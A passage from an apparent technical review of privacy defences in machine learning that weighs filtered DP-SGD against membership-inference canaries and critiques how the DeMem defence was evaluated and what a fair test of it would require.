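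Modi and colleagues attacked the filtered networks with a wide range of canaries, including some designed to evade the filter. Leakage fell in every case, sometimes to almost nothing, with a negligible loss of accuracy. They also looked for an onion effect and found no ordinary example as exposed as the canaries were under unfiltered DP-SGD. DP-SGD's clipping and noise may help prevent this effect because they still protect the examples the filter keeps.

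The extra protection has no formal guarantee, and Modi and colleagues note that better attacks could raise their measure of it. Canaries are also outliers by design, so the filter is most likely to drop them. A rare but valid example that resembles a canary would be private for the same reason, but the network would learn little from it. Modi and colleagues report only mild harm to minority groups when the groups are large enough or the filter drops few examples, so small groups are at greater risk.

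### A fair test of DeMem

A fair test of a defence without a formal guarantee measures leakage on the most exposed examples, uses an attack suited to the defence, and compares the results with those of DP-SGD tuned to the same accuracy. Luo and Li's experiments partly meet the second requirement but not the first or third.

The DeMem evaluation used LiRA, a strong attack, but did not adapt it to adversarial training, which fits the network to altered images alongside or in place of the originals. Aerni and colleagues' attack on SimCLR became about three times as successful when it used the encoder and the quantity that training optimized. An attacker could similarly query a DeMem network with altered images, which might reveal memorization that LiRA missed.

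Luo and Li average leakage over all training examples, so the drop from 20.29% to 12.39% could come entirely from moderately exposed images, while the most exposed remained almost certain to be detected. They broke leakage down by memorization score for DP-SGD but not for DeMem, although doing so would require no new training because they already have the networks and the scores.

Luo and Li's DP-SGD baseline reached 38.64% accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-10 images, compared with 80.10% for DeMem, and they give no leakage figure for the baseline. Aerni and colleagues lost only about six points of accuracy with their most private version of DP-SGD. Adversarial training makes private learning harder, so a tuned baseline might still be less accurate than DeMem, but Luo and Li do not report tuning theirs.

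Mislabelled canaries would be an especially useful test for DeMem. They have high losses early in training, so its penalty would make the network fit them more closely. If leakage on these canaries still fell, fitting hard examples earlier might protect them. If it rose, DeMem would be reducing average leakage while increasing it for the examples it was meant to protect.
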